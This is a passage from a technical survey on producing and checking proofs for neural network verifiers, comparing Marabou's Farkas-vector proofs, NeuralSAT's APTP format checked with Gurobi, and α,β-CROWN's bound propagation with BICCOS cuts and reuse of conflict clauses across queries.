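The checker receives the query and the proof tree together in a text format (JSON in the 2023 version). Misreading the tree is harmless because any tree the checker accepts is a valid proof, even if it differs from the one Marabou produced. But if the checker misreads the query, the theorem applies to a different problem, which is dangerous.

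Imandra itself is also part of the trusted base, because a bug in the prover could let it accept a false theorem. The developers note that others could repeat the work in provers such as Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Rocq, and two provers are unlikely to have the same bug. If the checker runs as exported OCaml code, the trusted base also includes the export tool, the OCaml compiler, the Zarith library and the hardware.

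Even if all of this works, the theorem is about an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The network that people deploy computes in floating point and rounds at nearly every step. Consider a network with one input $x$ between 1 and 3 and the output

$$y = \max(x + 10^8, 0) - 10^8.$$

The ideal network always outputs $x$, so the property $y \ge 0.5$ holds and has a valid certificate. Many deployed networks use single precision, in which neighbouring numbers around $10^8$ are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds $x + 10^8$ to $10^8$ for every permitted input. As a result, the deployed network always outputs 0, which violates the property even though the proof is correct.

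These weights are contrived, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually far smaller, but even small errors matter when an output is close to the limit the property sets. One remedy is to add a safety margin to the property. If rounding can change the output by at most $\varepsilon$, then proving $y \ge 0.5 + \varepsilon$ for the ideal network guarantees $y \ge 0.5$ for the deployed one. In the example, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 3, and the ideal network doesn't satisfy $y \ge 3.5$, so the proof would rightly fail. The value of $\varepsilon$ also has to be proved, taking into account the number format and the order in which the deployed software adds the terms of each weighted sum.

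## NeuralSAT: short proofs that leave the arithmetic to the checker

Marabou has to justify every bound it derives, so its developers must write a proof rule for each bound-tightening method or switch the method off. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, whose verifier NeuralSAT came second in VNN-COMP 2024, avoid this work in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). Their proofs list the branches the verifier pruned, without a reason for any of them. A separate program, APTPchecker, uses the commercial solver Gurobi to confirm that each branch is empty.

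### What the proof file contains

APTP stands for "activation pattern tree proof", and an activation pattern is a list of neurons with their phases. Whenever the verifier prunes a branch, it records the phases it had fixed there. It can prune by any method, including ones that have no proof rule. Duong and colleagues added this recording step to NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

Here is the three-leaf proof of the two-neuron query from 2022 in the new format:

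```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_0 2.0))
(assert (<= X_0 3.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.25))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.5))
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

The first five lines name the inputs, the output and the neurons, and the next six repeat the query. Only the last assertion is the proof itself, and it has one line per leaf. `N_1` is the value of neuron 1 before its ReLU, so `(< N_1 0)` makes the neuron inactive.

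Marabou's proof of the same query stores a Farkas vector at two of these leaves. The APTP file has no multipliers, bounds or lemmas. It doesn't contain the network's weights either, because the checker reads them from the network file.

The saving grows with the network. The largest fully connected network in the experiments has 3,072 neurons. In Marabou's current encoding, a Farkas vector for it would have more than 6,000 entries, or about 49 kilobytes if the program stores the zeros. A leaf ten splits deep takes about 150 bytes in the APTP format, plus a share of the declarations, which appear only once. (This is an estimate from the two formats. The paper measures proofs by the number of leaves and gives no file sizes.)

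Since the file lists leaves rather than a tree, the checker first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree. The paper's example has four neurons, so there are 16 combinations of phases. Its four leaves fix one, two, three and three neurons, so they cover 8, 4, 2 and 2 combinations. No two leaves overlap, so together they cover all 16. Deleting a line from the file would leave some combinations uncovered, and the checker would reject the proof before solving anything.

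### How the checker refutes a leaf

APTPchecker builds a model of the network, the input range and the violation. For each leaf, it adds the listed phases and runs Gurobi to search for a solution. The checker returns "uncertified" if Gurobi finds one, and "certified" if Gurobi reports that every leaf is infeasible.

The model is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable $p$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron with input $b$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $f$, the constraints are

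$$f \ge b, \quad f \ge 0, \quad f \le u\,p, \quad f \le b - l\,(1 - p), \quad p \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ turns the last inequality into $f \le b$, so $f = b$. Setting $p = 0$ gives $f \le 0$, so the output is zero. Unlike the triangle relaxation, these constraints describe the ReLU exactly, provided $l$ and $u$ are valid bounds. The checker computes those bounds itself, so a false bound in the verifier doesn't affect it.

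In the two-neuron example, the linear constraints at each of the three leaves contradict each other, so Gurobi can prove every leaf infeasible with linear programming alone.

Real leaves are usually harder, because the verifier prunes most branches long before it has fixed every phase, so the phase variables of the remaining neurons are still open. Gurobi starts by letting each open $p$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle relaxation. If that relaxation has a solution, Gurobi may have to split on the open variables and run its own branch-and-bound search below the leaf.

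The paper's correctness argument treats each leaf as a simple linear program, but its measurements show that most are not. The leaves of NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 601 neurons with open phases. "Certified" still implies UNSAT, since the encoding is exact either way. But the time to check a leaf has no useful limit, because solving a MILP can take exponential time. Isac and colleagues' checker needs only a few sums per leaf.

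This also explains why APTP proofs can be so short. For the network with $n$ pairs of identical neurons, a proof tree with the triangle relaxation needs at least $2^n$ leaves. An APTP proof of the same query could consist of a single split, and Gurobi would have to solve the rest of the problem. The argument that short proofs for every UNSAT query would imply NP = coNP doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to checkers that run in polynomial time.

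One advantage of solving the leaf again instead of checking a vector is that it can produce a counterexample. When a Farkas vector fails, Marabou's checker can't determine whether the branch is empty. But if Gurobi finds a solution to an exact model, that solution includes an input to the network. Running the network on that input shows the violation, unless the solution meets the constraints only because of a numerical tolerance. The published algorithm returns only "uncertified", but reporting the input would be easy to add.

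### Making the leaves easier, or skipping them

The core of the checker is about 600 lines of Python. Another 200 lines contain optimisations, without which many proofs take too long.

The most effective one is stabilisation. Before opening any leaf, the checker estimates the range of each neuron's input, layer by layer. If the range doesn't cross zero, the neuron has only one possible phase for the permitted inputs, and an ordinary linear constraint can replace its phase variable. For the other neurons, the checker tries to tighten the upper or lower bound by optimisation until the range no longer crosses zero.

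In the two-neuron query, this step fixes neuron 1 as active and neuron 2 as inactive, which makes the model infeasible before the checker processes any leaf.

The second optimisation, which the paper calls pruning, tries to refute several leaves at once. After refuting a leaf, the checker removes the last split and tests the parent. If the parent is also infeasible, the checker can skip everything else below it and move on to the next parent up. In the example, if the checker starts with the leaf where neuron 1 is inactive, the parent is the root, which is also infeasible, so it finishes after two problems instead of three. If it starts with one of the deeper leaves, it has to solve three problems to reach the root, the same number as without pruning.

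Since the model is exact, a parent is infeasible whenever both its children are. Testing a parent in a valid proof would therefore always succeed if Gurobi had unlimited time. But each step up leaves another phase open and can make the problem harder, so the checker needs a rule for when to stop climbing. A checker that never stopped would reach the root and verify the whole network by itself. The tree is in effect a suggestion for dividing the work into pieces that Gurobi can handle.

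Finally, the leaves are independent of each other, so the checker can solve several in parallel.

Compared with the plain checker, pruning alone raised the number of problems solved by 5% and stabilisation alone by 36%. Together they raised it by 46%, slightly more than the sum of the two gains. Before these optimisations, 17 proofs had more than 2,000 leaves, and the largest had over 10,000. Afterwards, the checker solved at most 1,000 subproblems per proof, and the most common number of open phases fell from about 400 to about 100.

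The current checker stabilises neurons only once, for the whole input range. Fixing a few phases often narrows the ranges of later neurons, so *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests repeating stabilisation inside parts of the tree.

### Tests on 400 queries

The experiments used 16 image classifiers. Eight were convolutional, with 320 to 3,920 neurons, and eight were fully connected, with 64 to 3,072 neurons and up to 1.7 million weights. For each network, Duong and colleagues drew random robustness queries, which test whether small changes to an image can change its classification, until they had 25 that were UNSAT.

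The NeuralSAT evaluation left out ACAS Xu because verifiers can solve it without splitting on neurons. Marabou does split on neurons there, though, and ACAS Xu is the benchmark with the most published data on Marabou's proofs. The evaluation also left out residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, because the checker doesn't support them yet.

Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds for verification, proof production and checking together. The table gives the number of queries that passed all three stages:

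| | Fully connected (200) | Convolutional (200) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |

The comparison is between two complete toolchains, and Marabou's slower search probably accounts for much of the gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which checker is better.

The conference slides contain a fairer test. Duong and colleagues took 54 queries that Marabou had verified, extracted APTP proofs from those runs, and timed both checkers. The slides list means of 4 seconds for Marabou's checker and 3 for APTPchecker, medians of 204 and 9, and maximums of 785 and 38. The mean and median labels must have been swapped, since 54 times with a maximum of 785 seconds can't have a mean of 4. With the labels corrected, both checkers had a median time of a few seconds, but the mean for Marabou's checker was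 more than 20 times the mean for APTPchecker.

Surprisingly, solving the leaves again can take less time than adding up stored vectors. One likely reason is that Marabou's checker also has to confirm the bound-tightening lemmas, which made up most of the vectors in its ACAS Xu proofs. APTPchecker ignores lemmas and can skip whole subtrees. The slides omit how many processor cores each checker used and whether Marabou had removed unneeded lemmas first. Removing them cut checking time by a factor of six on the CORA benchmark, so that step could greatly affect the comparison.

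In a further experiment, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each ran in two configurations. Each configuration verified between 337 and 400 of the queries, and APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the resulting proofs. The paper plots the running times without giving averages, but it describes checking time relative to verification time as highly variable. Some small trees were too hard to check because a few of their leaves had very many open phases.

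The two verifiers divide the work differently. The next table describes the proofs from the best configuration of each:

| | Leaves, mean | Leaves, median | Open phases, mean | Open phases, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT prunes earlier, so its proofs are shorter but their leaves are harder to solve. A verifier that is good at pruning can therefore produce proofs that are slow to check. Duong and colleagues suggest using the fastest settings while developing a network, then switching to settings that split more once all the properties hold. The checker would then have more leaves to solve, but they would be easier, and it could solve them in parallel.

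The paper reports no faulty proofs, and its experiments included no deliberately wrong ones, so they measure how many correct answers the checker can confirm in time but not how well it catches mistakes. SoundnessBench offered a good test, because in 2025 NeuralSAT answered UNSAT to 12 of its queries with planted counterexamples. APTPchecker should find a leaf with a solution for any of those networks it supports.

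### Trusting Gurobi

The checker has 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 in each verifier, but it relies on Gurobi to decide whether a problem is infeasible. Gurobi is a large closed-source program that computes in floating point, so the reduction in what one has to trust is smaller than the line counts suggest. Gurobi also uses branch and bound, so it prunes branches on the basis of rounded numbers and returns "infeasible" without recording why, which is the problem proofs of UNSAT were supposed to fix.

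Gurobi's errors can make the checker reject a correct proof or accept a wrong one. By default, Gurobi lets a solution violate each constraint by up to one millionth. Suppose the two-neuron query asked for an output of at least 0.0000005 instead of 0.25. The leaf where neuron 2 is inactive would still be empty, and a Farkas vector could prove it in exact arithmetic. But Gurobi would probably accept $f_2 = 0$ as within this tolerance, so the checker would reject a correct proof. That error is inconvenient but safe. It would be dangerous if rounding inside Gurobi eliminated a real solution, because the checker would then certify a false UNSAT answer. The same could happen if the checker's own bounds $l$ and $u$ were slightly too tight.

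Duong and colleagues state that their correctness argument assumes a correct solver. They propose running several solvers to guard against errors, and argue that proof checkers commonly trust a few external tools, such as theorem provers. The comparison is a little generous, because many provers pass every step through a small kernel designed to be easy to inspect, and Gurobi has nothing equivalent. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) sets a higher standard, saying that the checker should ideally be provably sound because a verifier that produces proofs is only as reliable as its checker.

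The abstract of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* calls the checking algorithm "proven correct". The proof is a short argument on paper, unlike the machine-checked theorem in Imandra. Duong and colleagues also wrote a simplified version of the checker, about 100 lines long, without the optimisations and with an invented test in place of Gurobi. They examined it with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program. CrossHair confirmed that this version returns "certified" exactly when every leaf passes the test, on all 58 paths it explored before reaching its time limit. This is useful evidence about the main loop, but it doesn't cover the construction of the MILP or the stabilisation step, where a mistake seems more likely.

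Rechecking the result with Gurobi is still useful because it can expose a bug in the verifier's bounds, or a rounding error in a verifier that computes at lower precision. The protection is weaker where the verifier and the checker use similar methods. For instance, NeuralSAT and APTPchecker both use neuron stabilisation, so a flaw in that method could cause NeuralSAT to produce a wrong answer and APTPchecker to accept it.

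### What a standard proof would still need

*PICID* criticises proofs of this kind for leaving out many details and placing the computational burden on the checker. Its developers say that NeuralSAT's proofs aren't directly comparable to their own, because checking them requires repeated calls to a MILP solver, and that the proofs would need more detail before anyone could translate them into a standard format. They expected NeuralSAT to be faster than PICID for this reason. But in the February 2026 version of the paper, they report that technical problems prevented them from generating and checking NeuralSAT's proofs, so they had not tested this expectation.

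How much elaboration a leaf needs depends on its open phases. If there are none, or if the triangle relaxation is already infeasible, a linear programming solver can supply a Farkas vector, which would become one arithmetic step in Alethe. The bounds used to build each triangle would also need proofs. If Gurobi has to split further, the elaboration must also include its splits and any extra constraints it derived. For a leaf with 600 open phases, the elaboration could be far longer than the APTP proof.

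Another option is to replace Gurobi with a MILP solver that produces certificates. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists cake_vipr, a formally verified checker for mixed-integer programming results. With such a solver, the APTP file could stay as short as it is now, and users would no longer have to trust the solver's "infeasible" results. The checker's translation of the network into a MILP, including its bounds, would still need a proof. The leaf certificates would also take up much of the space that the format saves, but only for users who want that level of assurance.

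## Fast bound-based verifiers: reusing pruned branches without exact certificates

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025 and, as Ladner and colleagues report, again in 2026. Like most verifiers, it answers UNSAT without a proof. However, the numbers it computes to prune a branch are very nearly a Farkas vector. Recent versions also turn pruned combinations of phases into constraints that help to prune other branches, and researchers working with Marabou carry such combinations over from one query to the next. This saves time, but later steps then rely on conclusions that nobody has checked.

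### Pruning by bounds

At most branches, α,β-CROWN bounds the safety margin without solving a linear program. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons and works back towards the input, replacing each neuron with a linear function that can only lower the result. This leaves a linear function of the network's input, which is easy to minimize by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes its term smaller.

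Take the network with $b_1 = x + 1$, $b_2 = x$ and $y = f_1 - f_2$, where $x$ lies between −2 and 2 and the violation is $y \le -0.25$. Since $f_1$ has a positive coefficient, it needs a lower bound. Both $f_1 \ge 0$ and $f_1 \ge b_1$ hold, so $f_1 \ge \alpha b_1$ holds for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The coefficient of $f_2$ is negative, so $f_2$ needs an upper bound, and the triangle relaxation supplies $f_2 \le (x+2)/2$. Together they give

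$$y \;\ge\; \alpha(x+1) - \frac{x+2}{2} \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x + \alpha - 1.$$

The minimum is −2 with $\alpha = 0$, −1 with $\alpha = 1$, and −0.5 with $\alpha = 1/2$. The value −0.5 is also the optimum of the linear program. α,β-CROWN finds good values of $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the bound.

A split adds an inequality on a neuron's input, $b \ge 0$ or $b \le 0$. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, showed how to use it during propagation by giving each split neuron a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Consider the branch where neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active. Here $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = x$, so $y = -x$, and the input range alone gives only $y \ge -2$. But $b_1 \le 0$ in this branch, so adding $\beta b_1$ can't increase the expression:

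$$y \;\ge\; -x + \beta(x+1).$$

With $\beta = 1$ the bound is 1, so the verifier can prune the branch. $\beta$ doesn't have to be exact, because any value strictly between 7/12 and 9/4 keeps the bound above −0.25.

These steps consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can perform for many branches at once. Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programs. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool, one GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems at the same time.

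### The multipliers are already a certificate

Every choice of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and $\beta \ge 0$ gives a feasible solution of the dual linear program. If that solution gives a positive bound on the margin, it is a Farkas vector once the violation is added to the constraints. Troxell and colleagues therefore classify α,β-CROWN's evidence as a dual certificate at each search node.

The multipliers are easy to read off. If a neuron's output has the positive coefficient $c$ when the propagation reaches it, the constraint $f \ge b$ gets the multiplier $\alpha c$ and $f \ge 0$ gets $(1 - \alpha)c$. With a negative coefficient, the upper side of the triangle gets $|c|$. Each $\beta$ is the multiplier of its split. For the branch above, the inequalities

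$$y \le -0.25, \qquad -f_1 \le 0, \qquad f_2 - b_2 \le 0, \qquad b_1 \le 0$$

all get the multiplier 1. After substituting $y = f_1 - f_2$ and $b_1 - b_2 = 1$, their sum is $1 \le -0.25$.

Rounding does little harm to such a certificate, because the checker can treat the stored $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as exact fractions, set any that are out of range to the nearest permitted value, and repeat the propagation in exact arithmetic. The hidden-layer variables then cancel by construction, and the checker uses the input range to bound the terms that remain. But it can't reuse the verifier's own bound, because α,β-CROWN computes that in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

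Exporting the final $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values would take at most about one number per neuron for each branch. For the largest fully connected network in the NeuralSAT experiments, which has 3,072 neurons, that is about 12 kilobytes per branch in single precision. The proof also needs the tree of splits.

Justifying the bounds $l$ and $u$ behind each triangle takes the most storage. α,β-CROWN also computes these bounds by propagation and optimises them together with the final bound. If the lower and upper bounds of every neuron each use a separate $\alpha$ for every earlier neuron, a network with $n$ neurons needs up to $n^2$ numbers, or about 38 megabytes in this example. This is manageable if all the branches share the bounds from the root, but if the verifier recomputes the bounds after each split, every branch needs its own set. A checker could instead compute cruder bounds itself, but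 some branches would then fail the check.

Checking needs no search or optimisation. In one set of experiments with α,β-CROWN, the developers ran 20 optimisation steps per bound, and a checker would only have to repeat the last propagation. That propagation would be much slower, though, because the checker would use exact fractions or directed rounding instead of fast GPU arithmetic.

As an alternative, Duong and colleagues tested exporting only the splits and having Gurobi solve each leaf again. This may not work for the networks on which α,β-CROWN is most useful. On image classifiers with 5.4 to more than 30 million parameters, CPLEX, a commercial solver similar to Gurobi, couldn't solve even the first linear relaxation within 200 seconds. A checker that starts from the multipliers doesn't have to solve the relaxation.

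Two recent projects build parts of such a checker. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in the theorem prover Lean and can check CROWN-type bounds exported by another program. The checker recomputes each bound and accepts any claim that is no tighter than its own result, so the check doesn't depend on how the other program found the bound. Lean can also propagate bounds itself, but only for what *TorchLean* calls "demo-scale graphs".

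*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions. One of its examples has two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons with $b_i = x_i - 3/4$, and the property $f_1 + f_2 \le 1/2$. The upper sides of the triangles simplify to $f_i \le x_i/4$, so adding them and applying $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ proves the property without a split. Neither project is close to certifying a complete α,β-CROWN search on a competition network.

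### From a pruned branch to a cut

In β-CROWN's search, branches don't share information. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduced BICCOS, a method that lets them do so and is now part of α,β-CROWN. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation but no true solutions.

The cuts use the phase variables of the mixed-integer model, in which $z_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the verifier prunes the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. No counterexample has both phases, so every counterexample satisfies

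$$z_1 + z_3 \ge 1.$$

In general, let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ be the neurons that a pruned branch fixes as active and inactive. The cut is then

$$\sum_{i \in Z^+} z_i - \sum_{i \in Z^-} z_i \;\le\; |Z^+| - 1.$$

When the phase variables are 0 or 1, the left side reaches $|Z^+|$ only if every neuron has the same phase as in the pruned branch, so the cut rules out only that combination.

The cut gives the same information as a conflict clause but can take effect sooner. A SAT solver can't use the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active" until one of the two is inactive. In a relaxation, $z_1$ and $z_3$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and the cut restricts them before any split. Suppose $b_1$ and $b_3$ both range from −2 to 2. The mixed-integer constraints imply $z_i \le 1 + b_i/2$, so the cut implies $b_1 + b_3 \ge -2$. That excludes $b_1 = b_3 = -1.5$ in every branch, including those where neither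 neuron has been split. It still allows $b_1 = b_3 = -0.5$, which no counterexample can have, so the cut doesn't replace a split.

To use cuts on a GPU, Zhou and colleagues extended GCP-CROWN, a propagation method that gives each cut its own nonnegative multiplier. The original version had no provision for cuts whose phase variables a split had already fixed, which could lead to incorrect results. The extension lets all the branches share one list of cuts, so the verifier doesn't have to rewrite the list for each branch. Without cuts, it reduces to β-CROWN. (Anyone who builds a checker from the published theorem should note a sign error. For an unsplit neuron with a negative coefficient, the theorem adds the term with $\alpha$, whereas the equations in its proof subtract it. Only subtraction agrees with the rule for active neurons when $\alpha = 1$.)

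A cut enters a Farkas certificate as one more row. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), which introduced GCP-CROWN, guarantees correct bounds only if the cuts are valid. A complete proof would therefore have to include the refutation behind each cut, much as Marabou's proofs include a vector for each bound-tightening lemma. It would also need a rule that phase variables are whole numbers. BICCOS uses this fact when it merges $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ and $z_1 - z_2 \le 0$ into $z_1 \le 0$. Adding the two cuts gives only $z_1 \le 1/2$, and $z_1 \le 0$ then follows because $z_1$ must be a whole number.

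### Dropping splits and testing again

A cut that lists every split of a pruned branch is useless in the rest of the same search tree. Every other open branch has the opposite phase at the neuron where its path separated from the pruned one, so it already satisfies the cut whatever values the other variables take. The cut can help only if it involves fewer neurons.

BICCOS removes some of the splits from a pruned branch and computes the bound again. If the bound still rules out a violation, the remaining splits give a stronger cut. The verifier scores each neuron by how much the bound rose when the search split it, then removes the splits on neurons with a zero multiplier and a low score. It keeps every split whose neuron has a positive multiplier. In the experiments, the threshold for a low score was the median, and the verifier made one attempt per branch, only during the first 40 rounds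 of the search.

The new test is necessary because a refutation can depend on a split whose multiplier is zero. An active split adds $b \ge 0$ and replaces the triangle with $f = b$, but the multiplier $\beta$ measures only the use of $b \ge 0$. In the branch where neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active, the refutation with $\beta = 1$ doesn't use $b_2 \ge 0$, so neuron 2's multiplier is zero. But without neuron 2's split, $f_2$ has only the triangle's upper bound, and the best bound on $y$ falls to −0.5.

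Neuron 1 could have been removed from the same branch, although its multiplier is 1. With neuron 2 active and $\alpha = 1$ for neuron 1, the bound is $y \ge (x+1) - x = 1$, which gives the stronger cut $z_2 \le 0$. The selection rule misses this cut because it keeps neuron 1 for its multiplier and neuron 2 for its score. PICID avoids the extra bound computation by reading the phases from a complete certificate. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as future work, turning the clauses that SAT-based verifiers learn into cuts.

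BICCOS also looks for cuts before the main search. It grows several shallow search trees that split on different neurons, uses the cuts from each tree in all the others, and then continues with only the tree it expanded most often. A cut from one tree can help in another even if it lists every split on its branch. In the main search, BICCOS explores branches near the root first, because they have fewer splits and so yield shorter cuts.

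### What the cuts achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on seven classifiers of small images and on several competition benchmarks, using one H100 GPU. The next table gives the percentage of queries that each configuration proved UNSAT. The MIP cuts come from CPLEX. The automatic configuration adds the extra trees, the MIP cuts or both, depending on the size of the problem.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN, MIP cuts | BICCOS, basic | BICCOS, extra trees | BICCOS, automatic |
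|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
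| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| cifar100-2024 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The basic version of BICCOS improved on β-CROWN everywhere, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Its cuts matter most on the larger networks, because CPLEX returned no cuts for cifar100 and tinyimagenet. On oval22, which has smaller networks, CPLEX's cuts helped far more than BICCOS's, and combining the two worked best.

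According to the paper, the extra trees give a significant boost, with 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv as evidence, but the table lists that figure under the automatic configuration. The extra trees alone did better than the basic version on two benchmarks, worse on four and the same on the other four. No configuration uses cuts without strengthening, so the experiments don't measure the effect of strengthening separately.

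BICCOS sharply reduced the number of branches on some benchmarks. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN visited an average of 63,810 branches per solved hard query, compared with 18,614 for the basic version of BICCOS and 9,903 for the automatic version. On CNN-A-Mix-4, however, the average rose from 1,566 with β-CROWN to 26,609 with basic BICCOS. One likely reason is that each average covers only the queries that configuration solved, and BICCOS solved additional queries that probably needed very long searches.

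The extra trees took about 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening added 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries. Easy queries can therefore become slower. Many hard queries also remain open. On cifar100-2024, up to 84% of the queries could be UNSAT, but no configuration proved more than 62.5%.

### Conflicts inherited by the next query

Users often run a verifier on many similar queries about one network. For example, they try one radius after another to find how far an image can change before its classification might change. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse the conflict clauses from earlier queries.

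This is safe when the new query is a refinement of the old one. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of allowed inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of outputs that count as violations. A query $q_2$ refines $q_1$ if both concern the same network and

$$\mathcal{X}(q_2) \subseteq \mathcal{X}(q_1), \qquad \mathcal{Y}(q_2) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}(q_1).$$

Suppose $q_2$ has a counterexample with a certain combination of phases. Its input is in $\mathcal{X}(q_2)$ and therefore in $\mathcal{X}(q_1)$, and its output is in $\mathcal{Y}(q_2)$ and therefore in $\mathcal{Y}(q_1)$, so it is also a counterexample to $q_1$ with the same phases. So if $q_1$ has no counterexample with a combination of phases, neither does $q_2$, and every conflict clause for $q_1$ is valid for $q_2$.

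The two-neuron query with $y \le -0.25$ gives the clause "neuron 2 is not active". The verifier can reuse this clause for a new query with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y \le -0.5$, but not for one with $y \le 1$, because $x = 1$ makes neuron 2 active and gives $y = 1$.

At the start of a query, the method loads the inherited clauses into the SAT solver CaDiCaL. At each branch that Marabou's bounds leave undecided, it gives CaDiCaL the phases fixed so far. If these phases contradict a clause, Marabou prunes the branch. If the clauses force further phases, Marabou adds the corresponding bounds. The published pseudocode builds new clauses from the splits on the path to a refuted branch and does not use a certificate to shorten them.

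Elsaleh and colleagues tested three tasks:

| Task | Average time without reuse | With reuse | Solved without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe radius, 1,000 images of digits | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 |
| Input splitting, 491 queries | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 |

In the third task, the verifier looked for a small set of pixels that determines a traffic sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could use. For those images, reuse reduced the average set size within the time limit by about 0.5%, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels. The verifier also often reached a given size sooner with reuse.

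The input-splitting queries came from training a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When a query reached its time limit, the verifier halved the input region, and both halves inherited the parent's clauses. Reusing clauses made verification 1.92 times as fast, although the clauses pruned a branch or forced a phase only 1.7 times per query on average. This is possible because a single prune near the root can eliminate a large part of a search, but it means the whole gain depends on very few events. The paper describes the method as suitable for any verifier based on branch and bound, but the experiments used only Marabou. A GPU verifier that processes thousands of branches together would have to make a SAT call for each branch or find a way to batch the calls.

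In all three tasks, the inherited clauses come from queries that did not end in UNSAT. After an UNSAT answer, the radius search tries only larger radii, and those queries aren't refinements. It moves to smaller radii only after a SAT answer, and those queries can inherit the clauses learned before the verifier found the counterexample. The input-splitting queries inherit from a parent that timed out, and the pixel queries from a parent that timed out or returned SAT. A proof-producing verifier would normally have no reason to keep a proof for such a parent. To certify an UNSAT answer that depends on inherited clauses, it would have to store the refutation behind each clause. If the queries differ only in their variable bounds, the old Farkas vector remains valid, as it does when a split tightens the bounds.

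### Merging the certificates of two branches

A verifier can also reuse a numerical bound. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proposes a rule for two branches that together cover their parent. If one dual certificate proves $g^\top v \le \tau_1$ in the first branch and another proves $g^\top v \le \tau_2$ in the second, then

$$g^\top v \le \max(\tau_1, \tau_2)$$

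holds in the parent.

In the two-neuron network, the relaxation at the root proves only $y \ge -0.5$. After a split on neuron 2, the branches prove $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge 1$, so the merged lemma is the stronger bound $y \ge 0$. No Farkas vector for the original relaxation can prove this lemma, so a checker would need the certificates of both branches and the merge rule.

The proposal's example has one input between 0 and 1 and the output $y = \max(2x - 1, 0) - \max(1/2 - x, 0)$. The left half gives $y \le 0$, the right half gives $y \le 1$, and merging them gives $y \le 1$. That is correct, but the paper has already derived $y \le 1$ without a split, so the example shows no benefit. The paper applies the rule only to this two-neuron network, reports no experiments, and releases no software.

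The theorem also suggests reusing a merged lemma globally, which is safe only if the parent is the whole query. Suppose the verifier splits the left half again and merges the results into the lemma $y \le 0$. That lemma would be false on the right half, because $y = 1$ at $x = 1$. The paper elsewhere requires every shared lemma to hold for the whole input domain, and an implementation would have to enforce this.

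### What one unsound prune does

If a verifier wrongly prunes a branch in an ordinary search, it misses only the counterexamples in that branch. It can still find any others, and the next query starts a new search.

Reusing a wrongly pruned branch carries the error into later searches. Suppose rounding or a bug leads BICCOS to prune a preliminary-tree branch that contains a counterexample. Without cuts, the main search would reach the same counterexample in a different branch, where the bound might not rule it out. The false cut excludes the counterexample from the main search as well.

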